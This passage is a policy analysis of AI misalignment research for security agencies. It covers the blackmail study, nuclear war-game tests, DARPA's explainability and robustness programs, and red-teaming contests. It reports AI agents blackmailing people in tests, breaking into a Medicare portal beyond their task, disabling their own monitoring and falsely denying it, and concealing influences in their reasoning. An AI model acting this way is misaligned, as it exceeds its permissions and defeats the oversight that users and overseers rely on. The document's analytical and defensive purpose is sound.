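David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, went much further and called the study "irresponsible". He said that the researchers had to rewrite the prompt more than 200 times to get their headline, and that a year later nobody had seen such behaviour outside a test (Fox Business' *Expert rips 'irresponsible' AI study over blackmail scenarios*).

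If the researchers did rewrite the prompt 200 times to produce blackmail, the 96% figure is almost no evidence of how often an ordinary office agent would blackmail someone. But a military also has to worry about enemies, who can do the same. An enemy who could plant emails in an agency's system would need only one set of emails that makes the agent act against its user, and the experiment shows that such emails exist.

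The result may be out of date. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the blackmail and espionage scenarios on four newer models and found no harmful actions in 48 runs. The test was small, with six blackmail runs per model. A model that blackmailed people 39% of the time would still produce no blackmail in six runs about one time in twenty (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). Some of the blackmail runs also stopped before the model finished its answer. Even so, blackmail rates of 80% or 90% would almost certainly have shown up.

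The replication's explanation is that the scenarios have been public for so long that developers now train their models to refuse them. If so, the newer models may have learned to behave well in these scenarios without becoming more trustworthy. Anthropic also found that its models blackmailed less when they suspected that the scenario was fake. To find out whether the problem has gone away, a security official would need scenarios that developers have not seen.

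### Language models as wartime leaders

Researchers have also tested language models in simulated crises between states, so officials have reasons to worry about AI advice beyond the tests set in offices. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries in war games. Most of the models escalated, some started arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons, with no reliable pattern that could have predicted it. Lamparth and colleagues found the same year that models in a simulated US–China crisis could be more aggressive than national-security experts. The models in both studies are now several generations old.

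In 2025, Kenneth Payne of King's College London and Baptiste Alloui-Cros examined nearly 32,000 decisions by AI models in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a standard game about cooperation and betrayal. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when opponents exploited them, while Google's Gemini played ruthlessly.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, then had three models lead rival nuclear powers through 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's move, announced an action and privately chose one, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models crossed the main thresholds in these shares of their games:

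| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2's record in the last column is less alarming than it looks, because random accidents caused both of its all-out wars. Payne had built in these accidents, which could make a chosen action more extreme. Gemini, by contrast, chose all-out war. No model ever made a concession, even when it was losing badly, although eight of the options were concessions.

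The most useful finding for a military tester is that GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time in open-ended games but every time in games with a deadline. In the open-ended games, its opponents came to treat it as harmless. The deadline games also had different storylines, so time pressure may not explain the whole change. Still, a tester who had tried only the open-ended games would have judged the model restrained and approved it for a commander who works under deadlines.

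Whether any of this is misalignment is debatable. Payne's models deceived their opponents, not their users, and a model playing a national leader in a nuclear crisis may be doing what the game requires. The results are clearer evidence that the models were hard to predict, which matters to a commander whether or not researchers call it misalignment.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers from CSIS and the company Scale AI, tested eight models on 151 scenarios. The researchers varied the country and wording, and asked each question five times. In crises, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions.

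If every question were equally hard, 43% agreement would mean that a model gave its usual answer about 85% of the time, since 0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44. At least four of its five answers would then match on more than 80% of questions. At least four matched on only 67%, so the models must have been fairly consistent on some questions and close to guessing on others. Part of the variation may come from the order of the options, which the researchers shuffled each time.

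Seven of the eight models were most likely to recommend using nuclear weapons when they advised North Korea. That might be a bias or a fair guess about how North Korea behaves, and the benchmark has no correct answers to show which. The language of the question can also affect the recommendation. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese.

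Governments can answer such findings by keeping a human in charge, as seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form. This prevents a model from launching a missile, but a model could still give a leader a list of options that it would have ranked differently a minute later.

### An insider, a foreign agent, a bug or an advertisement

CNAS sees experiments like Anthropic's as early signs of a fault that testing can miss. People who work in security often interpret them as examples of a problem they already know how to handle, and each interpretation leads to a different remedy.

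*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) treats a misaligned model in a government agency like a disloyal employee. American policy defines insider risk as the threat that somebody with authorised access will do harm "wittingly or unwittingly". This definition fits a model well because it applies whether or not the model meant any harm. The paper warns that the government's programs for detecting insider risks have not yet adapted to AI. The natural remedy is to give models limited access, watch them for unusual behaviour and withdraw their access when something looks wrong.

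Some safeguards against insiders would have to change for AI models. Agencies often require two people to approve a dangerous action. If one person in 100 is untrustworthy and the two are independent, the chance that both are untrustworthy is one in 10,000. Two copies of the same model share the same faults, so the chance could stay at one in 100. The second approval would have to come from a person or a different developer's model.

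Congress has mostly focused on foreign AI. In June 2025, days after Anthropic published its study, a House committee on competition with China held a hearing on AI (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025)). Its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, played a clip from *The Matrix* and spoke of a rogue AI army, then warned that China was racing to build such systems. That day, he and the Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, introduced a bill to ban the federal government from using Chinese and Russian models.

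Such a ban would protect government data but would do little about blackmail, since Claude and Gemini resorted to it more often than DeepSeek. Krishnamoorthi did recognise that the problem was not only Chinese, saying that no AI from either country should be released until people know it is safe. He also said he was working on a bill to require alignment with human values. According to thezvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Neal Dunn, a Republican member, asked about the blackmail test and sleeper agents, so the research had reached at least one lawmaker with no obvious stake in it.

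Cybersecurity agencies treat misalignment as a type of software failure. On 30 April 2026 the NSA (2026), America's signals intelligence agency, issued guidance on AI agents with its Australian counterpart and others. The agencies list misaligned objectives and deceptive outputs as "behavior risks", according to the trade publication GovConExec, and advise organisations to handle them within existing cybersecurity frameworks. CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, sums up the remedies as limited autonomy, restricted access and continuous monitoring. In June a House subcommittee on cybersecurity held a hearing that covered AI agents, AI coding tools and critical infrastructure (Hendrix (2026), in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*).

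This advice is practical, because an email agent that could not read about Kyle's affair could not have threatened to reveal it. But a model has no faulty line of code to correct, and training it to refuse to blackmail in that scenario would fix only one symptom of the underlying problem.

Sacks offers the most dismissive reading, that the research is a form of advertising. In October 2025, while White House AI czar, he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). That complaint was about state regulation, but he later criticized the blackmail study along the same lines. On this reading, officials should discount the findings and resist new rules.

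Anthropic has an interest in how people see AI risk, but the experiment also reflected badly on the company, whose best model tied for the highest blackmail rate among the five leading models. An official who suspects Anthropic's motives could ask a government laboratory to repeat the experiment, which would be more useful than ignoring it.

### Two talks to an audience of researchers

Mark Beall and Steve Kelly took the danger more literally. Both spoke at an event in Washington that the research group FAR.AI held with CNAS and RAND. FAR.AI dates the talks 31 May 2025. Beall helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center and now does government relations for the AI Policy Network. Kelly is a former National Security Council official.

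Beall (2025), in *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, described a race against China for economic and military power, and humanity's race to deal with superintelligence before it escapes control. He wanted alignment research funded on the scale of the Manhattan Project and called it perhaps the most critical defensive technology. He also wanted soldiers to get AI quickly and armed forces to be "twice as lethal at half the cost", so he combined the adoption argument with a fear of catastrophe.

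Beall also testified at the House hearing a few weeks later, where he asked Congress for a classified program to test models for loss of control. He was more cautious about China there. He had told the researchers that America probably needed a "grand bargain" with Beijing, but he told the committee to consider a "narrow dialogue" if uncontrollable AI seemed imminent.

Kelly (2025), in *National Security & Defense*, distinguished active loss of control, in which a powerful model overcomes its safeguards, from passive loss, in which people rely on AI until they can no longer judge its advice. He worried that China's untested army might be especially prone to passive loss, and wondered whether Xi Jinping might trust AI more than his generals. Better alignment would help against active loss but could make passive loss worse, because people rely more on a tool that rarely fails, so commanders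 would also need practice working without AI.

Kelly mentioned that some people at the event doubted that scheming models were real. Neither he nor Beall referred to the blackmail experiment, and the 16-model study came out after their talks, so it cannot have created their views, though it gave Beall's side a vivid example. Similar worries appear elsewhere in Congress. At a quiet meeting of lawmakers in 2026, Eli Crane, a Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether the AI race might mean "simultaneously engineering our own destruction" (Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*). It is unclear from his question what prompted it.

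### The incidents of 2026

Real misbehaviour should persuade more officials than a staged experiment. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from documents that the Australian government later gave to parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then found a flaw in the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

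This agent met an obstacle and got around it by a method its users had not asked for, though nobody had threatened it or left it with only one way out. That makes the case a better guide to real risk than the blackmail test. The harm was limited, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he did not believe the agent had accessed personal information (SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026)). The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, which might have behaved better.

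OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, nearly eight weeks later, after reviewing billions of runs. It took another 29 days to tell the Australians, in an email on 10 September that described a "security vulnerability". The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff first saw it the next afternoon. They treated it as a possible software flaw and spent several days confirming it. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

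The staff were right that the portal had a flaw, and they needed to fix it. But the repair protected one website, and only OpenAI could correct the agent's readiness to break into websites. The April guidance on AI agents, which Australia's cyber agency had helped to write, was of little use here because it covers how organisations can limit their own agents, and this agent belonged to someone else.

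Albanese raised the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the slow disclosure (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*). His government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the case has strengthened its plans for an AI safety law in 2027. In Australia, at least, the break-in had more effect on policy than a year of argument about blackmail did.

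Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported in August that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into an outside company during a hacking test because a contractor had accidentally left it connected to the internet. Meta was the third large developer to disclose such a breach, after Anthropic and OpenAI. The model was supposed to be hacking something, so the breach looks more like poor containment than a wrong objective.

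In October OpenAI described two cases in which its AI agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). One agent then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said that the cause might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. These cases are a problem for the cybersecurity agencies, whose advice depends on continuous monitoring. An agency would at least have to run its monitors where the AI agent cannot change them.

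### What Washington did

White House officials met Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others on 4 August to discuss how the government should review powerful models before release. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) noted that the meeting followed several incidents in which models seemed to have gone rogue. The incidents were not the only cause, since officials were already discussing a plan in May for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI that federal, state and local governments use (Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026)).

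Under the resulting voluntary framework, developers give the government early access to their most powerful models, 30 days before release according to Semafor, and agencies test the models' hacking abilities against classified benchmarks (Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). The White House finalised the framework in August but has not published it (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026)). Secrecy may stop developers from training their models to pass the tests, which is an advantage given the blackmail replication, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the tests are any good.

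By these accounts, officials turned evidence about how models behave into a test of what models can do. The two are related:

chance of a break-in = chance that the agent can × chance that it tries, if it can.

A hacking benchmark measures how skilled a model is at breaking into systems. The Medicare breach was alarming because an agent with a research task tried to break in at all. If the classified tests don't measure whether a model will try this, they could give the same score to a skilled model that stays within its instructions and an equally skilled one that does not.

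Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that lawmakers attacked the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc" while companies pitched ideas to keep receiving federal contracts. These pitches modestly support the adoption argument, because they suggest that suppliers expected to lose government business if their models misbehaved. But a supplier can keep a contract by promising better security without ever studying why its model misbehaved.

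President Donald Trump then sent conflicting signals. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. On 4 October he announced an AI task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, the Washington Examiner reported. The two are compatible if Trump thinks AI is dangerous in the hands of enemies but dismisses the idea that it might escape control. An official who drafts security requirements could reasonably conclude that it is safe to raise stolen models and hostile hackers, but not loss of control.

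The government's own testers may feel the same pressure. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre is supposed to be independent, but its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Closer contact could bring their findings to the president's advisers sooner, but it could also make the testers hesitate to report that a model from a favoured company behaves badly.

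## What DARPA's explainable AI program left to interpretability research

Security agencies have funded research into dependable AI before, so the adoption argument can be checked against that record. The closest precedent for today's interpretability funding is DARPA's explainable AI program (XAI), which ran from 2017 to 2021. The rationale for it was much like the White House's in 2025. In *XAI* (2022), a notice about the program, the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) wrote that being unable to explain their actions to people would limit how effective autonomous systems could be.

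Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that the program aimed to help users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI. Eleven teams built explanation methods. A twelfth, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory ran the evaluation. DARPA had two users in mind: an intelligence analyst deciding which of an algorithm's finds to pursue, and an operator deciding which missions to give an autonomous vehicle.

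DARPA judged explanations by whether they helped people, so the teams had to run experiments with users. About 12,700 people took part, about 1,900 of them under supervision. The studies typically compared people who saw a system's explanations with people who did not. Researchers asked whether users liked the explanations, could predict what the system would do, knew when to distrust it, and did their own task better. In a 2021 retrospective, the program's managers conceded that one goal, a computational model of how explanation works, had been "a bridge too far". The psychology team produced descriptive models instead.

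### Two ways of explaining an output

A saliency map marks the parts of an input that most affected the output. Suppose that a network looks at an aerial photograph and reports a tank. To draw the simplest kind of map, a program would go through these steps:

1. Take the network's score *S* for "tank".
2. For each pixel *x*, work out how much the score would change if the pixel changed slightly, which is ∂*S*/∂*x*.
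3. Colour each pixel according to the size of that number.

If the score were *S* = 3*x*₁ + 0.1*x*₂, the first pixel would get a value of 3 and the second 0.1, so the first would stand out. Training uses the same kind of calculation to change the network's weights, whereas a saliency map leaves them unchanged. A popular variant, Grad-CAM, measures sensitivity at the network's last image-processing layer instead of at the pixels. Saliency maps existed before the program, and several of its teams built on them.

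A team led by Raytheon BBN, with researchers from MIT and elsewhere, matched individual neurons to concepts that people recognise. One way is to show the network many pictures in which people have outlined the wheels, and look for a neuron that is active mainly where the wheels are. When the network classifies a new picture, a program checks which of the matched neurons are active and writes a sentence using their concepts. Gunning and Aha give the example "this object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars".

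The method doesn't justify the word "because". The wheel neuron was active when the network's output was "bicycle", but the output might have been the same had the neuron been inactive. Charles River Analytics, which led another team, tried to establish causes by systematically adding and removing a concept and measuring how the system's behaviour changed.

The program also produced some evidence for Rosenblatt's claim that work on making AI safer can also make it more capable. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by Turek, the program's last manager, reports that one explanation technique raised a network's accuracy from 87.5% to 88.9% at identifying aircraft types, although DARPA had assumed that explainable models would perform worse. The technique checked whether the network was relying on the same kind of evidence as in training. Gains on birds and dogs were similarly small.

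### What the explanations did for people

DARPA helped fund a Georgia Tech study of whether explanations make a model easier to predict. For *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) recruited 280 online workers to predict the behavior of a model that answers questions about pictures, such as "Is it raining?" Some guessed whether the model would be right, and others guessed its exact answer. Each worker had 50 practice pictures and then 50 test pictures.

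Workers who learned the result after each practice guess did much better in the test. They correctly predicted whether the model would succeed or fail about 76% of the time, compared with 63% for workers without this feedback. They predicted the model's exact answer 51% of the time, compared with 21% without feedback. The researchers also showed some workers Grad-CAM maps, attention maps, or the model's confidence in its top five answers. None of these made a significant difference, with or without feedback.

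The maps did seem to contain useful information. A small network given Grad-CAM maps along with the questions predicted the model's failures 73% of the time, compared with 65% for one given ordinary image features instead. The network given maps had trained on far more examples than the workers saw. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to imagine patterns in the explanations.

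Explanations can also lead people to trust an AI system without teaching them much about it. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Druce, Harradon and Tittle had 18 people watch AI agents play Amidar, an Atari game. The researchers knew that such agents could be brittle, because removing a single enemy from the game had made one play significantly worse. One group saw only the game, while the other also saw how accurately the agent was judging its prospects, how familiar the situation was to it, and how it would do if the game changed slightly.

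On a five-point scale, user acceptance averaged 4.02 with explanations and 2.67 without. Trust averaged 3.32 with explanations and 2.6 without, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.058), although the paper's abstract describes the increase as significant. The group with explanations was only slightly better at predicting the agents' performance, though the study had so few participants that it could have missed a modest improvement. The gap in acceptance is not surprising, because the acceptance questions mostly asked whether the display helped people understand the agent, and one group's display had no explanations. An agency that measured success by acceptance would have rated the tool highly even though it barely improved users' predictions.

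In *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues summarise a larger study by Oregon State University's team, in which 124 people watched an agent choose targets in a simple strategy game. Some saw saliency maps, some saw bars showing the rewards the agent expected, some saw both, and some neither. Only people who saw both described the agent's reasoning significantly better than people who saw neither. Participants' success at predicting the agent's next move varied widely from one decision to the next and showed no sign of improving over 14 decisions.

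The after-action review, a procedure the US Army devised in the 1970s, then helped more. In these reviews, people compare what should have happened with what did and work out why. The Oregon State team adapted the procedure for AI by having users say what the agent should do before they saw its choice and explanation. In a later experiment, all users had the same explanations, but those who followed the procedure reported an average of 13.2 problems, compared with 6.3 for the rest. They also found more of the agent's ten known flaws, and a larger share of their reports were correct.

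Explanations sometimes helped people calibrate their trust. Researchers at Texas A&M, which led another of the program's teams, tested a fake-news detector that was right about 74% of the time. Mohseni, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection*, found that explanations did not improve people's performance at the task but helped them adjust their trust to the detector's limitations.

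The most encouraging result came from medicine. Rutgers University and GE Healthcare chose training examples that would best teach radiologists why an algorithm had or had not diagnosed a collapsed lung. According to Turek's slides, the radiologists could then predict the algorithm's diagnoses better than they could predict the condition. This suggests they had learned something about the algorithm, including its mistakes, and were not just making their own diagnoses.

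Turek's general lessons are consistent with these studies. People prefer AI that gives explanations, but explanations improve their work only when the task is hard enough that they need help. Explanations are most useful when the AI is wrong, and the effort of interpreting them can make people perform worse. A commander checking targets at the pace of the Iran campaign may therefore benefit little from an explanation that would help a radiologist.

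### Maps that survive the loss of the model

Some saliency maps may tell users very little about the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and redrawing the map at each stage. A map that describes the network's reasoning should change completely, because a network with random weights cannot recognise anything.

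Simple gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed, but guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works backwards through the network, produced nearly the same map throughout. Its maps also looked very much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines shapes without a trained model. An analyst who saw a tank's outline light up might conclude that the network had recognised the tank by its shape, even though a network that had learned nothing would have produced much the same map.

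Maps from two other methods looked misleading in a different way. They still showed the outline of a bird after several rounds of randomisation, even though their values no longer matched the original maps on which pixels counted for or against the answer. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that a method which fails these tests cannot help debug a model. Such a method is therefore unsuitable for checking whether a targeting system has learned to look for the wrong thing.

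*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) criticized the test, finding that its result depends on the task. When each picture contained two objects and only one determined the answer, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and gave visibly different maps for a random network. The method may therefore be more informative than the original test suggested, but it is hard to say how much more because nobody knows what the correct map should look like.

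A map can pass the test and still not be useful. Grad-CAM passed but did not help the workers in the Georgia Tech study. An explanation needs to be faithful to the model and give its user information they can act on, and researchers have to test these separately.

### From explaining outputs to tracing mechanisms

A saliency map of the report-sorting agent might show that the word "unconfirmed" mattered when the agent rejected a report of troop movements, but the analyst would still not know why. The agent might treat unconfirmed reports as unimportant, or it might recognise an important warning and discard it because vague warnings lower its score. To tell which, someone has to find out what the agent computed between reading the word and rejecting the report.

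By 2025 and 2026, much of the interpretability research in the alignment field was trying to find such intermediate steps, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. One obstacle is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, which limits the Raytheon team's method of giving each neuron a name. A popular tool for getting around this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the first network's activity into simpler parts. If *x* is the list of numbers that describes the activity at one layer, the autoencoder approximates it as

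*x* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ,

where each *d* is a pattern of activity that ought to correspond to one concept, or "feature", and each *z* says how strongly that feature is present. Training rewards the autoencoder for reproducing *x* accurately while keeping most of the *z* values at zero. Researchers look at what makes a feature active and give it a label. They can then strengthen or remove the feature and see whether the model's output changes, which tests whether the feature causes the behaviour. If removing a feature for "the analyst will probably mark this as wrong" made the agent forward more warnings, that would be good evidence that it had been protecting its score.

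Researchers have applied sparse autoencoders to large commercial models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, but it is less certain that the models use the features the autoencoders find.

### What carried over

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Adebayo and extends the randomisation test from saliency maps to sparse autoencoders, using language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Autoencoders often scored about as well on models with random weights as on trained ones. Features in trained models became more abstract in later layers, while those in random models mostly responded to single words or word pieces, but the scores missed this difference.

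*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the model. These partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and did equally well in a test of editing the model's behaviour. In artificial data with known true features, three of the four designs tested found only 7–9% of those features, while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. Tracing mechanisms is a more ambitious aim than highlighting pixels, but its results can also look meaningful when the method has learned little.

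However, the test is not clearly part of DARPA's legacy, because its lead author developed it during a residency at Google. The overlap between the two fields may come more from a common research literature than from the program.

DARPA's emphasis on testing explanations with people carried over less well. Heap and colleagues scored features by having one language model write a description of each feature and then use the description to predict where the feature would be active. This method is practical for thousands of features, but it doesn't show whether an analyst who read the description could predict the model's next mistake. Research on users continued elsewhere but had its own problems. At a 2025 seminar recorded in Dagstuhl's *Explainability in Focus*, Simone Stumpf of the University of Glasgow gave a talk called "Why are so many studies measuring XAI wrong?"

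The program also left a public collection of software, XAITK. The two autoencoder studies used tools made for autoencoders instead. Another of the program's tools had a clearer use in security. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon applied it to backdoored models from TrojAI, a program run by the intelligence agencies' research arm. Turek reports that in 2020 a person using the tool could identify tampered models better than automated systems alone.

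Some people kept working on the subject at DARPA. By March 2024 Turek was deputy director of the agency's information office, according to CSIS's *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024). Some of the program's university researchers probably went on to study mechanisms, and the Raytheon team's work on neurons and Charles River's experiments both resemble later interpretability research. But these resemblances don't show that the later work came from the program, or that it would have happened more slowly without DARPA's money.

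### DARPA's second attempt

DARPA has different interpretability goals for its AI Forge program. It complains in its guide for researchers that many current methods offer only correlations, such as "this feature mattered". It wants to know which internal mechanisms cause a decision and how they will behave under stress, so that operators can predict a model's behaviour as well as explain it afterwards. A saliency map could not meet that standard, and a sparse autoencoder would meet it only if its features passed tests like the ones above.

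The guide also covers agents, whose failures may come from an event many steps earlier. When a monitor detects an agent departing from its instructions, DARPA wants tools that produce testable hypotheses about the cause. Such tools might have helped OpenAI in October 2026, when it could not satisfactorily explain why its agents had weakened their own monitoring. DARPA is also asking for methods that rely only on a model's behaviour, since the military will not always have access to its internals.

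DARPA warns that automatically generated explanations could become "fluent but unfaithful narratives" that lead people to trust a system too much. This danger is greater now than in 2017, because a language model can write a persuasive reason for almost anything. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning usually left out the hints that had changed its answers. DARPA wants continuous checks on such explanations so that they do not become a means of deception.

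The guide retains the older program's concern for users. It calls for explanations suited to particular roles and benchmarks based on real missions, but doesn't specify how much a tool must improve an operator's predictions to count as a success. The earlier studies suggest that researchers could measure this improvement by asking operators to predict, before each run, whether an agent will fail, and comparing those who have the new tool with those who have only had practice and feedback. The comparison would be demanding, since no explanation in the Georgia Tech study did better than practice with feedback.

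## What military-funded robustness research covers and misses

While DARPA's explainable AI program looked for ways to understand models, other defence and intelligence programs looked for ways to stop enemies from fooling them. Their results are directly relevant to the adoption argument because adversarial robustness is one of the three subjects the White House told DARPA to pursue in 2025. The programs produced useful tests and some good backdoor detectors. But nearly all of this work assumes an attacker, and a model can learn the wrong objective without one.

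### How much change a classifier can withstand

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often very slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. DARPA (2019) described a stop sign with a few visual alterations. A person would still have understood it, but a self-driving car's software read it as a 45 mph speed limit.

To measure how well a classifier resists such changes, researchers first set a limit *ε* on how much an attacker may alter an input. Robust accuracy is then the share of inputs *x* for which

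*f*(*x* + *δ*) = *y* for every change *δ* no larger than *ε*,

where *f* is the classifier and *y* the right answer. Suppose a classifier labels 95 of 100 unaltered pictures correctly, and an attacker finds small changes that spoil 40 of those 95. Its ordinary accuracy is 95%, but its robust accuracy is at most 55%. The true figure may be lower, because a better attacker might spoil more pictures. Nobody can try every possible change, so a test that uses known attacks can make a classifier look more robust than it is.

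Randomised smoothing gets around this problem with a mathematical guarantee, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in its standard form in 2019. A program makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise of strength *σ* to each, and takes the label that the classifier gives most often. If the classifier gives that label with probability *p*, and *p* is above one half, then no change smaller than

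*R* = *σ* Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative probability. With *σ* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so *R* is about 0.64.

The guarantee holds against every attack within a distance of 0.64, including ones nobody has invented yet, but that distance is small. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every colour value in the picture, on a scale from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). Turning a single pixel from black to white changes three colour values by 1 each, a distance of √3, or about 1.73. The guarantee therefore covers faint noise spread across a picture, but not a sticker on a tank.

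### What GARD left behind

In 2019, DARPA announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), a program to defend AI models against attacks meant to fool them. According to Pentagon budget documents quoted in DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), existing defences were brittle because work had focused on individual attacks and testing was weak. DARPA wanted a theory of why models are vulnerable, defences that work against broad categories of attack, and more realistic tests.

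DARPA's *GARD* page describes four public tools released by researchers from Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google. Armory is a testbed for running defences against attacks in repeatable scenarios. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is a library of attacks and defences that began outside the program (DARPA, 2021). APRICOT is a dataset for studying how well printed patches fool object detectors in the real world. Google contributed a set of "test dummies", sample defences that each represent a common approach.

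GARD wound down in fiscal 2024, when the Pentagon requested $10 million for it. Matt Turek, who had managed the explainable AI program at its end, said GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and that the Pentagon's AI office had received some of the tools. DARPA lists the tools in its summary but does not say how much more robust they made any military system.

GARD's clearest legacy is a better way to measure how easily an enemy can fool a model, and its tools have lasted. Two Six Technologies' *Armory open-source strategy* describes how the company rebuilt Armory for JATIC, a Pentagon project that develops software for testing AI. Programmers were still updating the new version in July 2025, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox was still being updated that December, according to Good First Issue's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox*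 page. DARPA has also made robustness part of AI Forge.

### Whether models became harder to fool

Researchers have known since at least 2014 that AI can be manipulated through its inputs. A sceptic can fairly ask why anyone should fund more robustness research when this is still so easy to do.

Recent results support the complaint. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes recent defences whose developers had reported almost no successful attacks. When attackers adapted their methods to the defences, they succeeded more than 90% of the time. The developers had tested against a fixed set of attacks, much the same mistake that GARD set out to correct in 2019.

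Layered defences work better. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analysed a ten-day contest in which 217 active players tried to manipulate AI systems or extract protected data from them. About 98% completed the introductory task, but about 34% solved the last one, which had several steps of defence. That is progress for a company worried about casual misuse. It is less reassuring for an intelligence agency, because about 74 people still succeeded, and a foreign intelligence service would have more than ten days.

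These results are evidence against any promise that a few years of funding will produce models that nobody can manipulate. They don't show that the research was useless, because without the stronger attacks, buyers might still believe the figures near zero. A commander who knows that planted text can mislead a model can keep it away from untrusted documents or have a person check its work. But these restrictions limit the wider use promised in the adoption argument.

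GARD's record is also an imperfect guide to language models. Its researchers concentrated on classifiers, for which a tester usually knows the right answer. Whether a language model's answer is harmful is often a matter of judgement, and developers commonly use another model to make that judgement. The 2026 review reports that small changes in the style of an answer could shift, by up to 24 percentage points, the share of harmful answers that such a judge missed. A defence may therefore look stronger or weaker than it is, depending on the judge used.

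### Taking the attacks outdoors

Laboratory attacks may also work less well on a battlefield, where the light changes, vehicles move and several sensors watch the same scene. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) notes that researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks under conditions they controlled. The agency's SABER program, launched that March, is meant to find out what happens outside those conditions. DARPA's *SABER* page says the security risks of AI systems in real operations "remain largely unknown".

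SABER is building a red team to attack self-driving ground vehicles and drones that forces could deploy within one to three years. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes a plan lasting about two years. After four months of planning, the team spends nine months on four exercises against ground vehicles, improving its methods as it goes. It then repeats the process with drones and writes up the tactics that worked.

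The attackers must consider a ground vehicle's cameras and laser scanner together, and likewise a drone's colour and thermal cameras. They also receive different amounts of information about each system, which should show how much an enemy gains from inside knowledge. Nathaniel Bastian, the program's manager, wants them to examine the sensors, the data links and the surroundings as well as the model.

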